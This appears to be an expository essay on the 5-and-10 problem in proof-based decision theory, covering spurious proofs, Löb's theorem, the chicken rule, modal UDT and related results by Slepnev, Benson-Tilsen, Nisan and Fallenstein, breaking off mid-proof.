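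The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the usual argument. If an agent stops at the first suitable proof it finds, the argument works only if no contrary proof comes earlier, and the existence of a proof does not guarantee that. An agent could instead look for one particular sentence and ignore everything else, but the post considers this case uninteresting because the programmer has more or less ensured that the agent takes the $5.

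The agent in *Embedded Agency* is close to that second kind. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A=5 then U=x, and if A=10 then U=y". It takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Proofs that favour the ten have no effect on it, so it does not matter which proof comes first. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five. *Embedded Agency* says it "slightly cheated" here, because the only asymmetry between the actions is that the agent takes one when its search succeeds and the other by default.

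One reply to the objection is that the problem concerns what the agent could be thinking when it takes the five, rather than any particular algorithm. This reply comes with the concession that a breakdown is "not at all inevitable". A more direct answer is to exhibit an agent that treats both actions alike and for which line 6 is plainly true. This is easy with a provability oracle. If the agent queries the oracle in a fixed order, then a proof exists exactly when the agent "finds" it, and PA can derive the order from the source code.

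Suppose the agent asks about the five first and tries the payoff 5. The oracle says yes, and the agent records 5. For the ten it tries the payoff 0 before any other. If PA proves "if A=10 then U=0", the agent records 0 and takes the five. If PA does not, the agent carries on down its list until it reaches 10, and takes the ten. Its choice therefore satisfies

A=5 ↔ □(A=10 → U=0).

PA already proves that A=10 implies U=10, so the conditional inside the box amounts to A≠10. With only two actions, that is A=5, and the equation becomes

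A=5 ↔ □(A=5).

This is a Henkin sentence, so PA proves it and the agent takes the five. The levels give the same answer, because A=5 is true at level 0 and therefore at every level above. FairBot cooperates with its copy for the same reason. Thinking longer would not help the agent, since everything it could go on to prove is consistent with its choice.

This has little to do with PA's particular axioms. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that Löb's theorem makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences.

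### The order of search

Benson-Tilsen generalises the example to any finite number of actions a₁ to aₙ. Let uᵢ be the payoff the agent would really get from aᵢ. The payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and PA can prove "if the agent takes aᵢ, it gets uᵢ". For each action aᵢ, the agent goes down an ordered list of possible payoffs, asks the oracle about each, and stores the first payoff u for which PA proves "if the agent takes aᵢ, it gets u". It then takes the action with the greatest stored value, breaking ties in favour of the higher-numbered action.

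Let fᵢ be the first payoff on the list for aᵢ. If PA does not refute aᵢ, the only payoff it can prove for aᵢ is uᵢ, so the agent stores uᵢ. If PA refutes aᵢ, it proves every payoff for aᵢ, so the agent stores fᵢ. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoffs listed.

Three definitions say how. (In all of them, one value "exceeds" another if it is greater, or if it is equal and belongs to the higher-numbered action.)

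- aₖ is above aᵢ if uₖ exceeds uᵢ. Otherwise it is below aᵢ.
- aₖ dominates aᵢ if uₖ and fₖ both exceed fᵢ.
- aₖ is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The theorem states that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

At most one action can be safe. For any two actions, one is above the other. If the lower action dominates the higher one, the higher one is unsafe; otherwise, the lower one is unsafe. The remaining step is to prove that the agent never takes an unsafe action, which requires using Löb's theorem twice.

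Suppose some action aᵢ below aₖ dominates aₖ. If PA refutes aₖ, the agent stores fₖ for aₖ and either fᵢ or uᵢ for aᵢ. Both fᵢ and uᵢ exceed fₖ, so the agent does not take aₖ. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if it refutes aₖ, the agent does not take aₖ. By Löb's theorem, PA does refute aₖ, and if PA is sound, the agent takes a different action.

Now suppose the agent takes aₖ although some better action aᵢ is above it and aₖ does not dominate aᵢ. The agent can't have stored uᵢ, which would have won, so it must have stored fᵢ, and uₖ must exceed fᵢ. Since aₖ does not dominate aᵢ, its first guess fₖ must be less than fᵢ. If PA refuted aₖ, the agent would store fₖ and, because fₖ is less than fᵢ, would not take aₖ. Löb's theorem again gives a proof that the agent does not take aₖ, which contradicts the assumption.

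In the banknote example, let the five be action 1 and the ten be action 2. The true payoffs are u = (5, 10) and the first guesses were f = (5, 0). The ten is above the five. The five dominates the ten, because the five's true payoff and first guess are both 5, while the ten's first guess is 0. Only the five is therefore safe, so the agent takes it.

Now let both first guesses be 20, more than either note can pay. An action dominates another only if its true payoff exceeds the other's first guess, and neither 5 nor 10 exceeds 20. With no domination anywhere, only the action with nothing above it is safe, and that is the ten. The method of levels confirms this:

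| Level | Stored for the five | Stored for the ten | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | the ten (tie) |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | the five |
| 2 and above | 5 | 10 | the ten |

A fake proof misleads this agent at level 1, as it does the Newcomb agent, so PA does not prove that the agent takes the ten. PA plus Con_2 does prove it. But with f = (5, 0), PA alone proves that the agent makes a mistake.

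With other first guesses, a small detail can decide which note the agent takes. If f = (5, 10), the agent tries the true payoffs first and takes the ten, and PA proves that it does. Knowing its own action does this agent no harm, but its designer had to know the payoffs in advance. If f = (0, 0), the guessed payoffs are equal, and the agent takes the ten only because ties go to the higher-numbered action. It would take the five if the notes were numbered the other way round.

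Benson-Tilsen also proves that first guesses at least as high as every possible payoff are the only ones that guarantee the best action whatever the true payoffs are, and compares this strategy to the chicken rule. The agent could avoid the whole difficulty by working out the payoffs for other programs that output five or ten, which would be correct because this world responds only to the output. Benson-Tilsen mentions this approach but doesn't use it, because the theory is meant for agents that can find copies of themselves in the world by deduction, and such agents have to reason about their own output.

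### A searcher that returns only valid proofs

An agent might leave the proof search to a separate program and check the result. According to Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this kind. Slepnev gave a formal example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. If a program Q gives the agent a valid proof that some action a is best, the agent takes a. Otherwise, the agent works out the decision itself.

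Here, "a is best" means exactly that if the agent takes a, it gets u, and if it does not take a, it gets at most u. A proof of this has to mention what the agent does when it receives that same proof, but no proof is long enough to contain itself. Slepnev avoids this problem by having the statements refer to the program Q, whose code is short, instead of the proof that Q returns.

Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does not take action 1, it gets at most 5". Q searches all proofs in order and returns a proof of X if there is one. (X and Q refer to each other, which the diagonal lemma permits.) Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds the proof, and the agent checks it, takes action 1, and gets 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because the agent did take action 1. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can prove this,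 so by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q therefore finds the proof, and the agent takes action 1.

The agent could not have caught a mistake at any step, because Q returned a valid proof of a true statement and the agent verified it. Q caused the problem by leaving out every other proof, including any proof that action 2 is best, and the agent can't learn about those proofs by checking the one it receives. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions. Soundness is therefore not enough for the "mathematical intuition subroutine" in Dai's original proposal, because which proofs it selects also matters.

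Q is deliberately harmful, but Slepnev thinks a designer could build a bad searcher by accident. If the branch of the world program that pays 10 contains a long, complicated computation, the proof that action 2 is best must work through it. The spurious proof for action 1 can ignore that branch and stays about as short as before. A searcher that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may then return the spurious one, even though that search order sounds harmless. If the long branch pays 0 instead of 10, the same searcher leads the agent to the right action for a bad reason.

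This weakness affects agents that compare actions. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, contrasts them with agents that take an action once they have proved that it achieves a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7. Such an agent never has to value an action it rejects. It needs only one conditional, whose antecedent is true because the agent takes the action.

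Realistic agents can seldom prove that an action is optimal, but Fallenstein's note shows that the problem also affects agents that don't maximise exactly. Its example is an agent with a built-in fallback action, which it abandons only if it proves within a time limit that some other action yields more. This agent still needs a value for the fallback, and Slepnev's construction carries over easily. If the fallback is taking the ten, the agent can prove that taking the ten yields 1 and switch to the five. The conditional "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 1" is then true because the agent doesn't take the ten.

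### Repairs by proof length

Honest proofs are often short, while a spurious proof has to work through the agent's whole decision to show that the agent rejects the action. Several proposals try to exploit this difference. The simplest is to search for short proofs first. *Embedded Agency* says this works for the two banknotes, where the honest conditionals follow directly from the world's code. But a spurious proof can be short too, and it hardly grows when the world becomes harder to predict. If we replace the world program with a provably equivalent but more convoluted one, the shortest proof will be a spurious one that bypasses the convolutions.

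Slepnev's 2010 agent has a fixed limit on proof length. If the limit is high enough, the agent finds a proof of the correct payoff as well as any spurious one. "The ten pays 0" then does no harm, because the agent also proves "the ten pays 10" and goes by the largest payoff. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev objects that the limit is a "magic constant" which nobody can derive from the world program alone. Removing the limit and stopping at the first proof for each action brings the original problem back.

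*A model of UDT without proof limits*, another of Slepnev's posts, lets the proofs themselves set the limit. The agent works in three steps:

1. Search until there is a proof of "if A=a then U=u" for every action a. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs.
2. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one that refutes some action. If there is one, take that action.
3. Otherwise take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

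Suppose step 1 finds a proof that the ten pays 0. That proof is probably longer than the world's source code, since a proof must at least state what it proves. For a world this simple, 10^L is therefore more than enough room for a proof that the ten pays 10, and for the short argument that combines the two into a refutation of the ten. Step 2 finds the refutation and the agent takes the ten, which pays 10. The proof system has then proved a falsehood, so if it is sound, step 1 can't have found a proof that the ten pays 0.

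A commenter asked why the bound has to grow so fast when L+1 would cover every proof that step 1 considered. One answer was that with L+1 the agent might act on a conditional whose proof is only slightly shorter than its rival's, and a small difference in length is a poor reason to call one natural and the other spurious. With 10^L, step 2 forces the rivals' proofs to be far longer. Another participant thought L+1 would be fine in practice and that the faster growth mostly makes the agent's behaviour easier to prove.

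Slepnev acknowledges that the method fails when the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the genuine ones, although he had not yet found a problem where that happens. The method also depends on how the world program is written, so the proof that the agent succeeds may not hold for a logically equivalent program. He accepts this because he does not want all programs that return the same value to count as the same decision problem. It still seems a real drawback, because Dai's theory was meant to work however the agent's copies are embedded in the world, and here rewriting the program without changing any payoff could remove the guarantee.

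A reader of the halting-oracle post suggested using proof length to identify spurious conditionals. The reader would call "if P then Q" silly when its shortest proof works by refuting P or proving Q outright. The reply was that someone could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and lead such a test into Löbian traps. Any guarantee would then depend on the fine details of how the system orders its proofs, and nobody knew how to reason about those formally. A later conjecture by Scott Garrabrant also tied counterfactuals to proof length, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against it.

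*A simple approach to 5-and-10*, from 2018, drops the preference for any particular proof. The agent collects every table of payoffs that it can prove correct and values each action at the highest payoff listed for it in any of these tables. The true table is among them, so the agent values the ten at 10 or more. It would prefer the five only if it could prove that the five pays at least 10, and taking the five would then show that the proof system is unsound. This works only with an oracle, because the agent must know that it has collected every table. A reader of the post pointed out that if the agent stops at a maximum proof length instead, nobody knows whether the problem returns.

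In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs. Critch used it to get cooperation between bounded agents, but it also means that limiting the length of an agent's proofs doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid Löbian arguments.

### Adding the action to the axioms

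Another proposal leaves proof length alone and changes what the agent tries to prove. Instead of looking for a PA proof of "if A=10 then U=u", the agent adds A=10 to PA as an axiom and looks for a proof of U=u. This makes no difference, although it sounds closer to imagining that one takes the ten, because by the deduction theorem PA with the extra axiom proves U=u exactly when PA alone proves the conditional. If PA refutes A=10, the enlarged theory is inconsistent and proves U=u for every u.

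The same self-fulfilling proof can still rule out the ten if the agent first discards any action that is inconsistent with PA. This is because PA plus A=10 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves that the agent does not take the ten. Consider an agent that takes the better of the actions that pass this test, and takes the five by default if neither passes. If the ten passes, its only provable payoff is 10, so the agent takes it. The agent therefore takes the five exactly when PA proves that it does not take the ten. This is again A=5 ↔ □(A=5), so the agent takes the five. If the default is the ten instead, the agent takes the ten. The choice of default therefore determines what the agent does when PA is sound, even though the default applies only if PA is inconsistent.

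## What does an agent gain by doing whatever it is proved not to do?

The self-fulfilling proof against the ten works only because the agent acts in accordance with it. The chicken rule instead makes the agent immediately take any action that PA proves it does not take, whatever the payoff. A proof that the agent rejects the ten would then make the agent take it, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If PA is sound, no such proof exists.

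Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011. In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, he states it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Nesov later pointed out that the rule gives a much cleaner result in a thought experiment Slepnev had posed with an oracle.

### The agent with an oracle

Slepnev and Nesov's agent has a finite list of actions and a provability oracle for PA. It decides in three steps:

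1. Go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves A≠a for some action a, take a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u for which PA proves "if A=a then U=u". If some action has no such payoff, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

The agent is a program, but Slepnev notes in his slides that programs with provability oracles are equivalent to sentences of PA. Each question to the oracle corresponds to a boxed sentence, so the level method applies.

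Such an oracle reports only what PA proves, so an agent can do something that PA does not prove without making the oracle wrong. A reader suspected that the oracle is impossible because an agent could defy it, and proposed an agent that takes action a unless PA proves that it takes a, in which case it takes b. The sentence "this agent takes a" is equivalent to its own unprovability in PA, like Gödel's sentence G. If PA is consistent, it does not prove the sentence, so the oracle correctly answers no and the agent takes a.

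The post's example is Newcomb's problem, with A=1 for one-boxing and A=2 for two-boxing. The world program calls the agent once to fill box 2 and once to pay out. Two lemmas show that the agent one-boxes.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves "if A=1 then U=1,000,000" and "if A=2 then U=1,000".

Both conditionals can be proved by substituting 1 or 2 for the agent's output in the world program and computing the payment, without considering how the agent decides.

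**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other payoff for either action.

Suppose PA also proved "if A=1 then U=42". Together with Lemma 1, this would give a proof of A≠1. In step 1, the agent would then take an action that PA proves it does not take, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if PA is sound, and the same argument applies to two-boxing. In step 2, the agent therefore finds a million for one-boxing and a thousand for two-boxing, so it one-boxes.

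A program that always outputs 1 would do just as well in Newcomb's problem, but the agent above uses the same code for many different worlds. For example, when there are two banknotes on the table, it takes the ten.

### How much soundness the argument needs

Lemma 2 assumes soundness because a theory can prove a false statement without proving a contradiction, as Misha pointed out in a correction to the post. But if the agent has only two actions, Con_2 is enough because of the order of the checks in step 1.

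Suppose the agent checks one-boxing first. If PA proves A≠1, it also proves □(A≠1), by the first derivability condition. PA then proves A=1 from the agent's code, a contradiction. So for the first action on the list, the consistency of PA is enough to rule out a proof that the agent won't take it.

The same argument fails for the second action. The agent acts on a proof of A≠2 only if it has found no proof of A≠1, and PA cannot prove that a search fails. If PA proves A≠2, then PA can derive only that the agent took action 1 because the first search succeeded. PA can also formalise the previous paragraph's argument that a successful first search makes PA inconsistent. So PA proves its own inconsistency, which makes PA plus Con_1 inconsistent. This contradicts Con_2, the statement that PA plus Con_1 is consistent.

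PA cannot prove Lemma 2, because the lemma says that certain sentences are unprovable, and PA, if consistent, never proves that any sentence is unprovable. This puzzled another reader of the post. Any system that proves A=1 also proves A≠2, so a proof that the agent one-boxes seemed to trigger the rule and make the agent two-box. The reply was that only proofs in the agent's own system trigger the rule, and the proof that the agent one-boxes belongs to a stronger system, such as ordinary set theory. If the agent were built with set theory as its proof system, the argument would have to assume that set theory is sound.

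### What becomes provable about the actions

Under these assumptions, PA never proves that the agent won't take a particular action. In a world like Newcomb's, each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, and the order in which the agent tries the payoffs no longer matters. PA also stays consistent when A=a is added as an axiom, for every action a. By the completeness theorem, the agent then takes action a in some model of PA, so "if A=a then U=u" isn't vacuous in every model.

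For Slepnev, the main gain is a definition of optimality. If PA proves a payoff for each action, the agent takes the one with the highest payoff. That action stays the same if someone rewrites the world program in a provably equivalent form, because PA proves the same payoffs for both versions. The repairs based on proof length did not guarantee this.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares the rule to epsilon exploration, in which an agent takes every action with a small probability to get some data on each. An exploring agent sometimes actually takes the bad action, while an agent following the rule takes it only in models where PA has a fake proof.

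Those models determine the exact truth value of "the agent two-boxes", which we call T. Suppose again that the agent checks one-boxing first. It two-boxes only if PA does not refute one-boxing and does refute two-boxing. Refuting one-boxing is the same as proving T, so

T ↔ (¬□T ∧ □¬T).

The earlier Newcomb agent satisfies the same equation, because its searches for the contents of both boxes worked like a chicken rule. It two-boxes only at level 1, which gives

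T ↔ (Con_1 ∧ ¬Con_2).

If the agent checks two-boxing first, it two-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does not. Otherwise it one-boxes, either because PA proves that it does not one-box or because a million is more than a thousand. This gives T ↔ □¬T, the same equation as in the chocolate problem that rewards "no", and its solution is ¬Con_1.

| Level | One-boxing checked first | Two-boxing checked first |
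|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxes, by the chicken rule | two-boxes, by the chicken rule |
| 1 | two-boxes, by the chicken rule | one-boxes, by the chicken rule |
| 2 and above | one-boxes, for the million | one-boxes, for the million |

If Con_2 is true, the agent one-boxes whichever action it checks first, but the order changes what one must assume to prove this. PA plus Con_1 is enough if the agent checks two-boxing first, but the proof requires Con_2 if it checks one-boxing first.

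With n actions, the agent takes the first action on its list at level 0, the second at level 1, and so on through the list. From level n, it chooses based on the payoffs, provided PA can prove a payoff for each action. PA plus Con_n therefore proves that the agent makes the best choice.

### Nisan's formulas

Nisan defines the world as a function U that outputs a pair of payoffs, one for each of two players. The agent is a function of the code of U and an index i, which tells the agent whether it is player 0 or player 1. Its value is C or D, for "cooperate" and "defect", and the diagonal lemma allows its definition to mention the agent itself:

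1. If PA proves that the agent cooperates, it defects.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves that it defects, it cooperates.
3. Otherwise, it cooperates if there are numbers a > b such that PA proves "if I cooperate, my payoff is a, and if I defect, my payoff is b".
4. Otherwise, it defects.

This agent never breaks down, because it defects by default. In that respect it is less symmetric than Slepnev's agent, for which breaking down amounts to a third action, as Nisan remarks.

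Nisan's Lemma 1 describes the first two clauses, and it holds in every world:

- If PA proves that the agent cooperates, PA is inconsistent.
- If PA is inconsistent, the agent defects.
- If PA proves that the agent defects, PA plus Con_1 is inconsistent.
- If PA is consistent but PA plus Con_1 is not, the agent cooperates.

The agent defects at level 0 and cooperates at level 1, whatever the payoffs are. Nisan's other results assume Con_2, the statement that PA plus Con_1 is consistent. Under this assumption, neither of the first two clauses ever applies.

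In the simplest world, the payoff is a for cooperating and b for defecting. Nisan proves that the agent cooperates if and only if a is greater than b. If a is greater, PA proves both payoffs and clause 3 applies. The other direction requires ruling out that clause 3 applies because of some other pair of numbers. If it did, PA would prove two different payoffs for the same action and so refute that action, which Lemma 1 excludes.

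### The Prisoner's Dilemma against itself

In Nisan's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Both players use the same formula, one with index 0 and the other with index 1. Their action sentences therefore differ, so showing that PA proves the players act alike requires an argument.

Assume Con_2 and suppose player 0 cooperates. It cooperates because of clause 3, so PA proves a payoff a for cooperating and a smaller payoff b for defecting. In this game, cooperating yields 1 or −1 and defecting yields 2 or 0. If PA proved any other value, it would refute an action, which Lemma 1 rules out. So a=1 and b=0, since this is the only pair with a greater than b.

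Player 0 gets 1 for cooperating only if player 1 cooperates, and 0 for defecting only if player 1 defects. PA therefore proves that the players make the same move, so it also proves the payoffs 1 and 0 for player 1, and player 1 cooperates by clause 3. The same argument holds with the players swapped, so PA plus Con_2 proves that the players make the same move.

If Con_2 fails, then by Lemma 1 both players defect if PA is inconsistent, and both cooperate if PA is consistent but PA plus Con_1 is not. The players therefore act the same way in every case. PA proves this without any extra assumption and derives the payoffs 1 and 0 from it. Clause 3 applies to both players, and if Con_2 is true, they both cooperate.

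Nisan's original proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev thought that a properly defined agent shouldn't need it, and Nisan later posted the proof above. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem. Here, the chicken rule makes the players match at levels 0 and 1, before their payoffs affect what they do, provided both check their actions in the same order.

Because the definition favours defection, Nisan also checked the game with the effects of C and D exchanged, so that both players do well if both choose D. The proof for the original game does not carry over, because proving that the players choose D requires showing that clause 3 fails. Nisan first conjectured that both players choose D and later proved it, again assuming Con_2. Working through the levels gives the same result. Both players choose D at level 0 and C at level 1, which makes the payoff for C provably 0 and the payoff for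 D provably 1. Clause 3 therefore does not apply at any higher level, and both players choose D by default.

Slepnev claims the result only for identical agents with identical payoffs. A reader asked about an opponent that cooperates if and only if the other player makes the same move. Slepnev answered with an eight-step argument that his agent would break down and the opponent would defect, but he withdrew it when the reader found a mistake. He had reasoned that because PA can't prove his agent never plays chicken, it can't prove the two players act alike. But PA can't prove that about any agent with the rule, and it still proves that such an agent acts like itself.

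### Is there another way to be optimal?

Benson-Tilsen concludes in the paper on search order that the chicken rule, though it looks like a trick, is the only thing that guarantees optimal behaviour for the simple agents studied there. A later theorem of Benson-Tilsen's extends this to almost any way of using the oracle's answers.

The theorem concerns transparent worlds, in which PA proves some payoff for every action. The agent learns about the world only by asking an oracle whether PA proves "if A=a then U=u". The oracle answers yes to every payoff for an action that PA refutes, and to exactly one payoff for any other action. Its answers therefore give each action either one payoff or the label "refuted", and Benson-Tilsen calls this list a consequence profile. The agent must choose an action for every such profile, including profiles that never occur, so we can treat it as a function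 from profiles to actions.

We can find out what the agent does by starting with the profile in which every action has the label "refuted" and seeing which action the agent takes there. We then replace that action's label with its true payoff, look at the agent's choice again, and continue until the agent chooses an action it has already chosen. By the theorem, the agent actually takes this action, and the last profile correctly describes the oracle's answers.

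Benson-Tilsen's proof uses Löb's theorem, but the level method shows why the procedure works. At level 0, PA "refutes" every action. At any higher level, it "refutes" exactly the actions that the agent does not take at any lower level. The profile after k replacements is therefore the profile at level k. Once the agent repeats an action, the profile and the agent's choice stop changing.

The corollary is about agents that do as well as possible in every simple world, where a simple world looks up the agent's action in a table of payoffs. Suppose the procedure stops while some action b still has the label "refuted". The agent's choices up to that point did not depend on b's payoff. If we raise b's payoff above all the others, the agent will therefore go through the same profiles and make the same choice as before, but that choice will no longer be the best one.

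An agent that is optimal in every simple world must therefore take each action at some point while its label is still "refuted", which is the chicken rule. After that, the profile contains every true payoff, and the agent must pick the action with the highest one. The order in which it checks the actions may depend on the payoffs it has already seen. Its only other freedom is how to act on profiles outside this sequence, which doesn't matter because no level produces them.

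In the example of the two banknotes, PA "refutes" both actions at the start. Suppose the agent takes the five. The next profile then lists a payoff of 5 for the five and still labels the ten "refuted". If the agent takes the five again, the procedure stops and the agent really takes the five. This is the agent from the search-order example whose first guesses were 5 and 0. If the agent takes the ten instead, the last profile lists payoffs of 5 and 10, and the agent can choose the ten because it pays more.

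An agent could also take the ten at the start and then take it again while the other action is still labeled "refuted". It would get the $10, but only by luck, since it would also take the ten if the other note were a fifty.

The other safe strategy in Benson-Tilsen's paper is to start with a high guess, which works only if the payoffs have a known upper limit. The corollary allows any natural number as a payoff, so no guess is high enough for every world.

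### What the theorem leaves out

Transparency is a strong assumption. Benson-Tilsen points out that it excludes the most interesting worlds, those with several agents. If another agent also has a provability oracle, PA can't prove that the oracle ever answers no, because the oracle would answer yes to everything if PA were inconsistent. PA then often can't prove what the other agent does, so some actions may have no provable payoff. Nisan's two players avoid this only because they provably match.

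In such a world, Slepnev's agent can fail in step 2. A reader suggested giving an action a value of 0 if PA proves no payoff for it. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call it optimal, because such worlds often come from games between unequal players and he did not want to suggest that he had a good solution for those games.

The theorem also assumes that the agent reaches a decision on every possible profile. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether an agent could fail to reach a decision on a profile that never actually occurs and still be optimal.

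Finally, the agent is allowed to use only the oracle's answers about actions and payoffs. Benson-Tilsen had trouble defining the decision procedure sensibly when it could also read the world's code. For example, suppose two agents use the same procedure, and the first asks what that procedure should do. The first agent might conclude that anyone in the second agent's position should hand over all their resources to the first.

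### Payoffs that are real numbers

Step 3 has to compare payoffs. This is easy for whole numbers and fractions, but PA may be unable to settle whether two real numbers are equal. For example, let r be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if n codes a PA proof of a contradiction, and 0 otherwise. If PA is consistent, r is 0, but PA can't prove that. It can prove that r is less than any particular positive fraction, because it can check as many digits as necessary.

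*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, whose title uses Slepnev's forum name, points out this gap in the original agent. It adds that which of two payoffs is larger may depend on the agent's action. Its solution is to have the agent look for lower bounds. The agent spends a fixed time t searching for proofs of "if A=a then U≥u", where u is a fraction in lowest terms, and then takes the action with the highest bound.

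This agent needs neither an oracle nor the chicken rule. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves that one-boxing pays at least 1,000,000. The agent therefore takes an action for which it has proved a lower bound of at least 1,000,000. If the proof system is sound, that bound is true, and only one-boxing pays that much, so the agent one-boxes. Spurious low bounds are harmless, as they are for Slepnev's 2010 agent.

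The drawback is that the search has a time limit, so if two payoffs are close together, it may end before the agent has found bounds that separate them. An oracle that reports the highest provable bound would not solve this. If an action's payoff is π, PA proves that each fraction below π is a lower bound, so there is no highest one to report.

An agent that gives up when there is no highest bound also has a problem. If PA proved that the agent gives up, PA would refute every action and so prove arbitrarily high bounds for all of them. There would then be no highest bound, and the agent would give up. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent gives up.

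A commenter proposed that the agent prove both upper and lower bounds on each action's payoff, narrowing the intervals until they no longer overlap, and then act. This removes the time limit, but self-fulfilling proofs can mislead the agent again. If PA quickly proves A≠1, the agent may prove that one-boxing yields exactly 0 and two-boxing exactly 1,000. It then two-boxes, and everything it has proved is true. The chicken rule prevents this, as the commenter replied. But even with the rule, an agent choosing between payoffs of 0 and r never finishes, because the two intervals always overlap.

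### Does the rule cripple the agent?

An agent with the chicken rule has its own source code and a perfect oracle, which together determine its action, yet PA can't prove which action it takes. It seems perverse to improve a reasoner by preventing it from drawing a correct conclusion about itself.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the evidence comes from outside the agent's code. The agent pictures a number just before selecting it and at no other time, so anyone with its brain scans can show that it will select the five. If the agent's proof system includes the result of the scan as an axiom, the system proves that the agent does not take the ten. The rule then makes the agent take the ten, which makes the axiom false. An agent that follows the rule therefore can't have a correct prediction of its own action among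 its axioms.

Such an axiom wouldn't help the agent compare the notes, because once its system proves that it takes the five, it also proves every possible payoff for taking the ten. In his post, Slepnev counts it as an advantage that the oracle keeps the world's determinism just outside what the agent's formal system can prove. The uniqueness theorem supports him for simple worlds. If an agent is optimal in all of them, PA refutes none of its possible actions, so PA can't prove which action it takes in any of them.

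The agent's ignorance is also limited to PA. PA plus Con_2 proves that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the rule allows the agent to know this theorem as long as its three steps use only PA. It is less clear that this helps with the brain scans, which are ordinary evidence. An agent that keeps them out of its proof system also loses whatever else it could learn from them about the world.

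A commenter on Slepnev's post at first thought that the chicken rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it yields a consistent theory of what would follow from each action. The commenter then noticed an easier way to get such theories, which is to replace the agent in the world program with another program that does the same thing but that PA can't analyse. But this requires first finding every copy of the agent in the world, and anyone who can do that has already solved the original problem. An agent with the chicken rule doesn't have to find its copies, because every copy has the rule in its code.

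## When does the best provable outcome differ from the best available one?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent with the chicken rule finds exactly one provable payoff for each action, and it is the payoff the action would really bring. But the only provable payoff isn't always the real one. In some worlds, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action and the agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff, yet a much simpler agent gets more.

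### Models as possible worlds

By the completeness theorem, PA proves "if A=a then U=u" exactly when U=u holds in every model of PA in which A=a holds. An agent that values actions by their provable payoffs therefore judges each action by what happens in all the models where it takes that action. Fallenstein, in *Third-person counterfactuals*, calls the models of PA "impossible possible worlds". In the standard model, the agent takes only the action it really takes, so it has to judge every other action by non-standard models.

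Philosophers usually select the relevant worlds by similarity. On Robert Stalnaker's and David Lewis's accounts, as Hájek summarises them in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the most similar worlds where A holds. (Hájek objects to both "most" and "similar".) If the agent is a deterministic program, it is logically impossible for it to act otherwise, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call the supposition that it does a "counterpossible". The proof-based agent does not use similarity, so every model in which it takes the action counts, however strange.

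Suppose PA is sound and the agent's valuation settles by level k. Then PA plus Con_k proves which action the agent takes, so Con_k fails in any model of PA where the agent takes an action it actually rejects. In such a model, either PA or PA plus one of the first few consistency statements is inconsistent. With the chicken rule, the agent takes the rejected action there because the model contains a fake proof that it doesn't.

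This does no harm in Newcomb's problem. An agent that checks one-boxing first uses only models at level 1 to value two-boxing, but the boxes pay the same at every level, so the value of $1,000 is correct.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar problem for evidential decision theory. An agent is almost certain to take a bad action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged, and it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The best action looks bad because the agent takes it only if something has gone wrong. For a proof-based agent, arithmetic would have to be inconsistent, and Fallenstein found a world in which that inconsistency would affect the payoff.

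### A payoff that depends on a proof

In Fallenstein's example, action 2 always gives the middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. Let the payoffs be 10, 5 and 0, and let A be true if the agent takes action 1:

U=10 ↔ A ∧ ¬□¬A
U=5 ↔ ¬A
U=0 ↔ A ∧ □¬A

If PA is sound, it never refutes an action that the agent takes. An agent that takes action 1 therefore gets 10, so action 1 seems clearly better.

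Modal UDT, Slepnev's best-first agent from the earlier treatment of Newcomb's problem, takes action 2. It goes through the payoffs from highest to lowest, trying action 1 before action 2 at each one.

Fallenstein's proof uses Löb's theorem to show that PA proves A → □¬A, meaning that if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't. By the theorem, it is enough for PA to derive this sentence from the assumption that the sentence is provable.

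1. Assume that PA proves A → □¬A. By the third equation, PA then proves A → U=0.
2. Assume also that the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves ¬A → U=5, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent can have taken action 1 only because an earlier search succeeded, so PA proves A → U=10 or A → U=5.
3. The agent gets only one payoff. Steps 1 and 2 together therefore give a proof of ¬A, which means □¬A.

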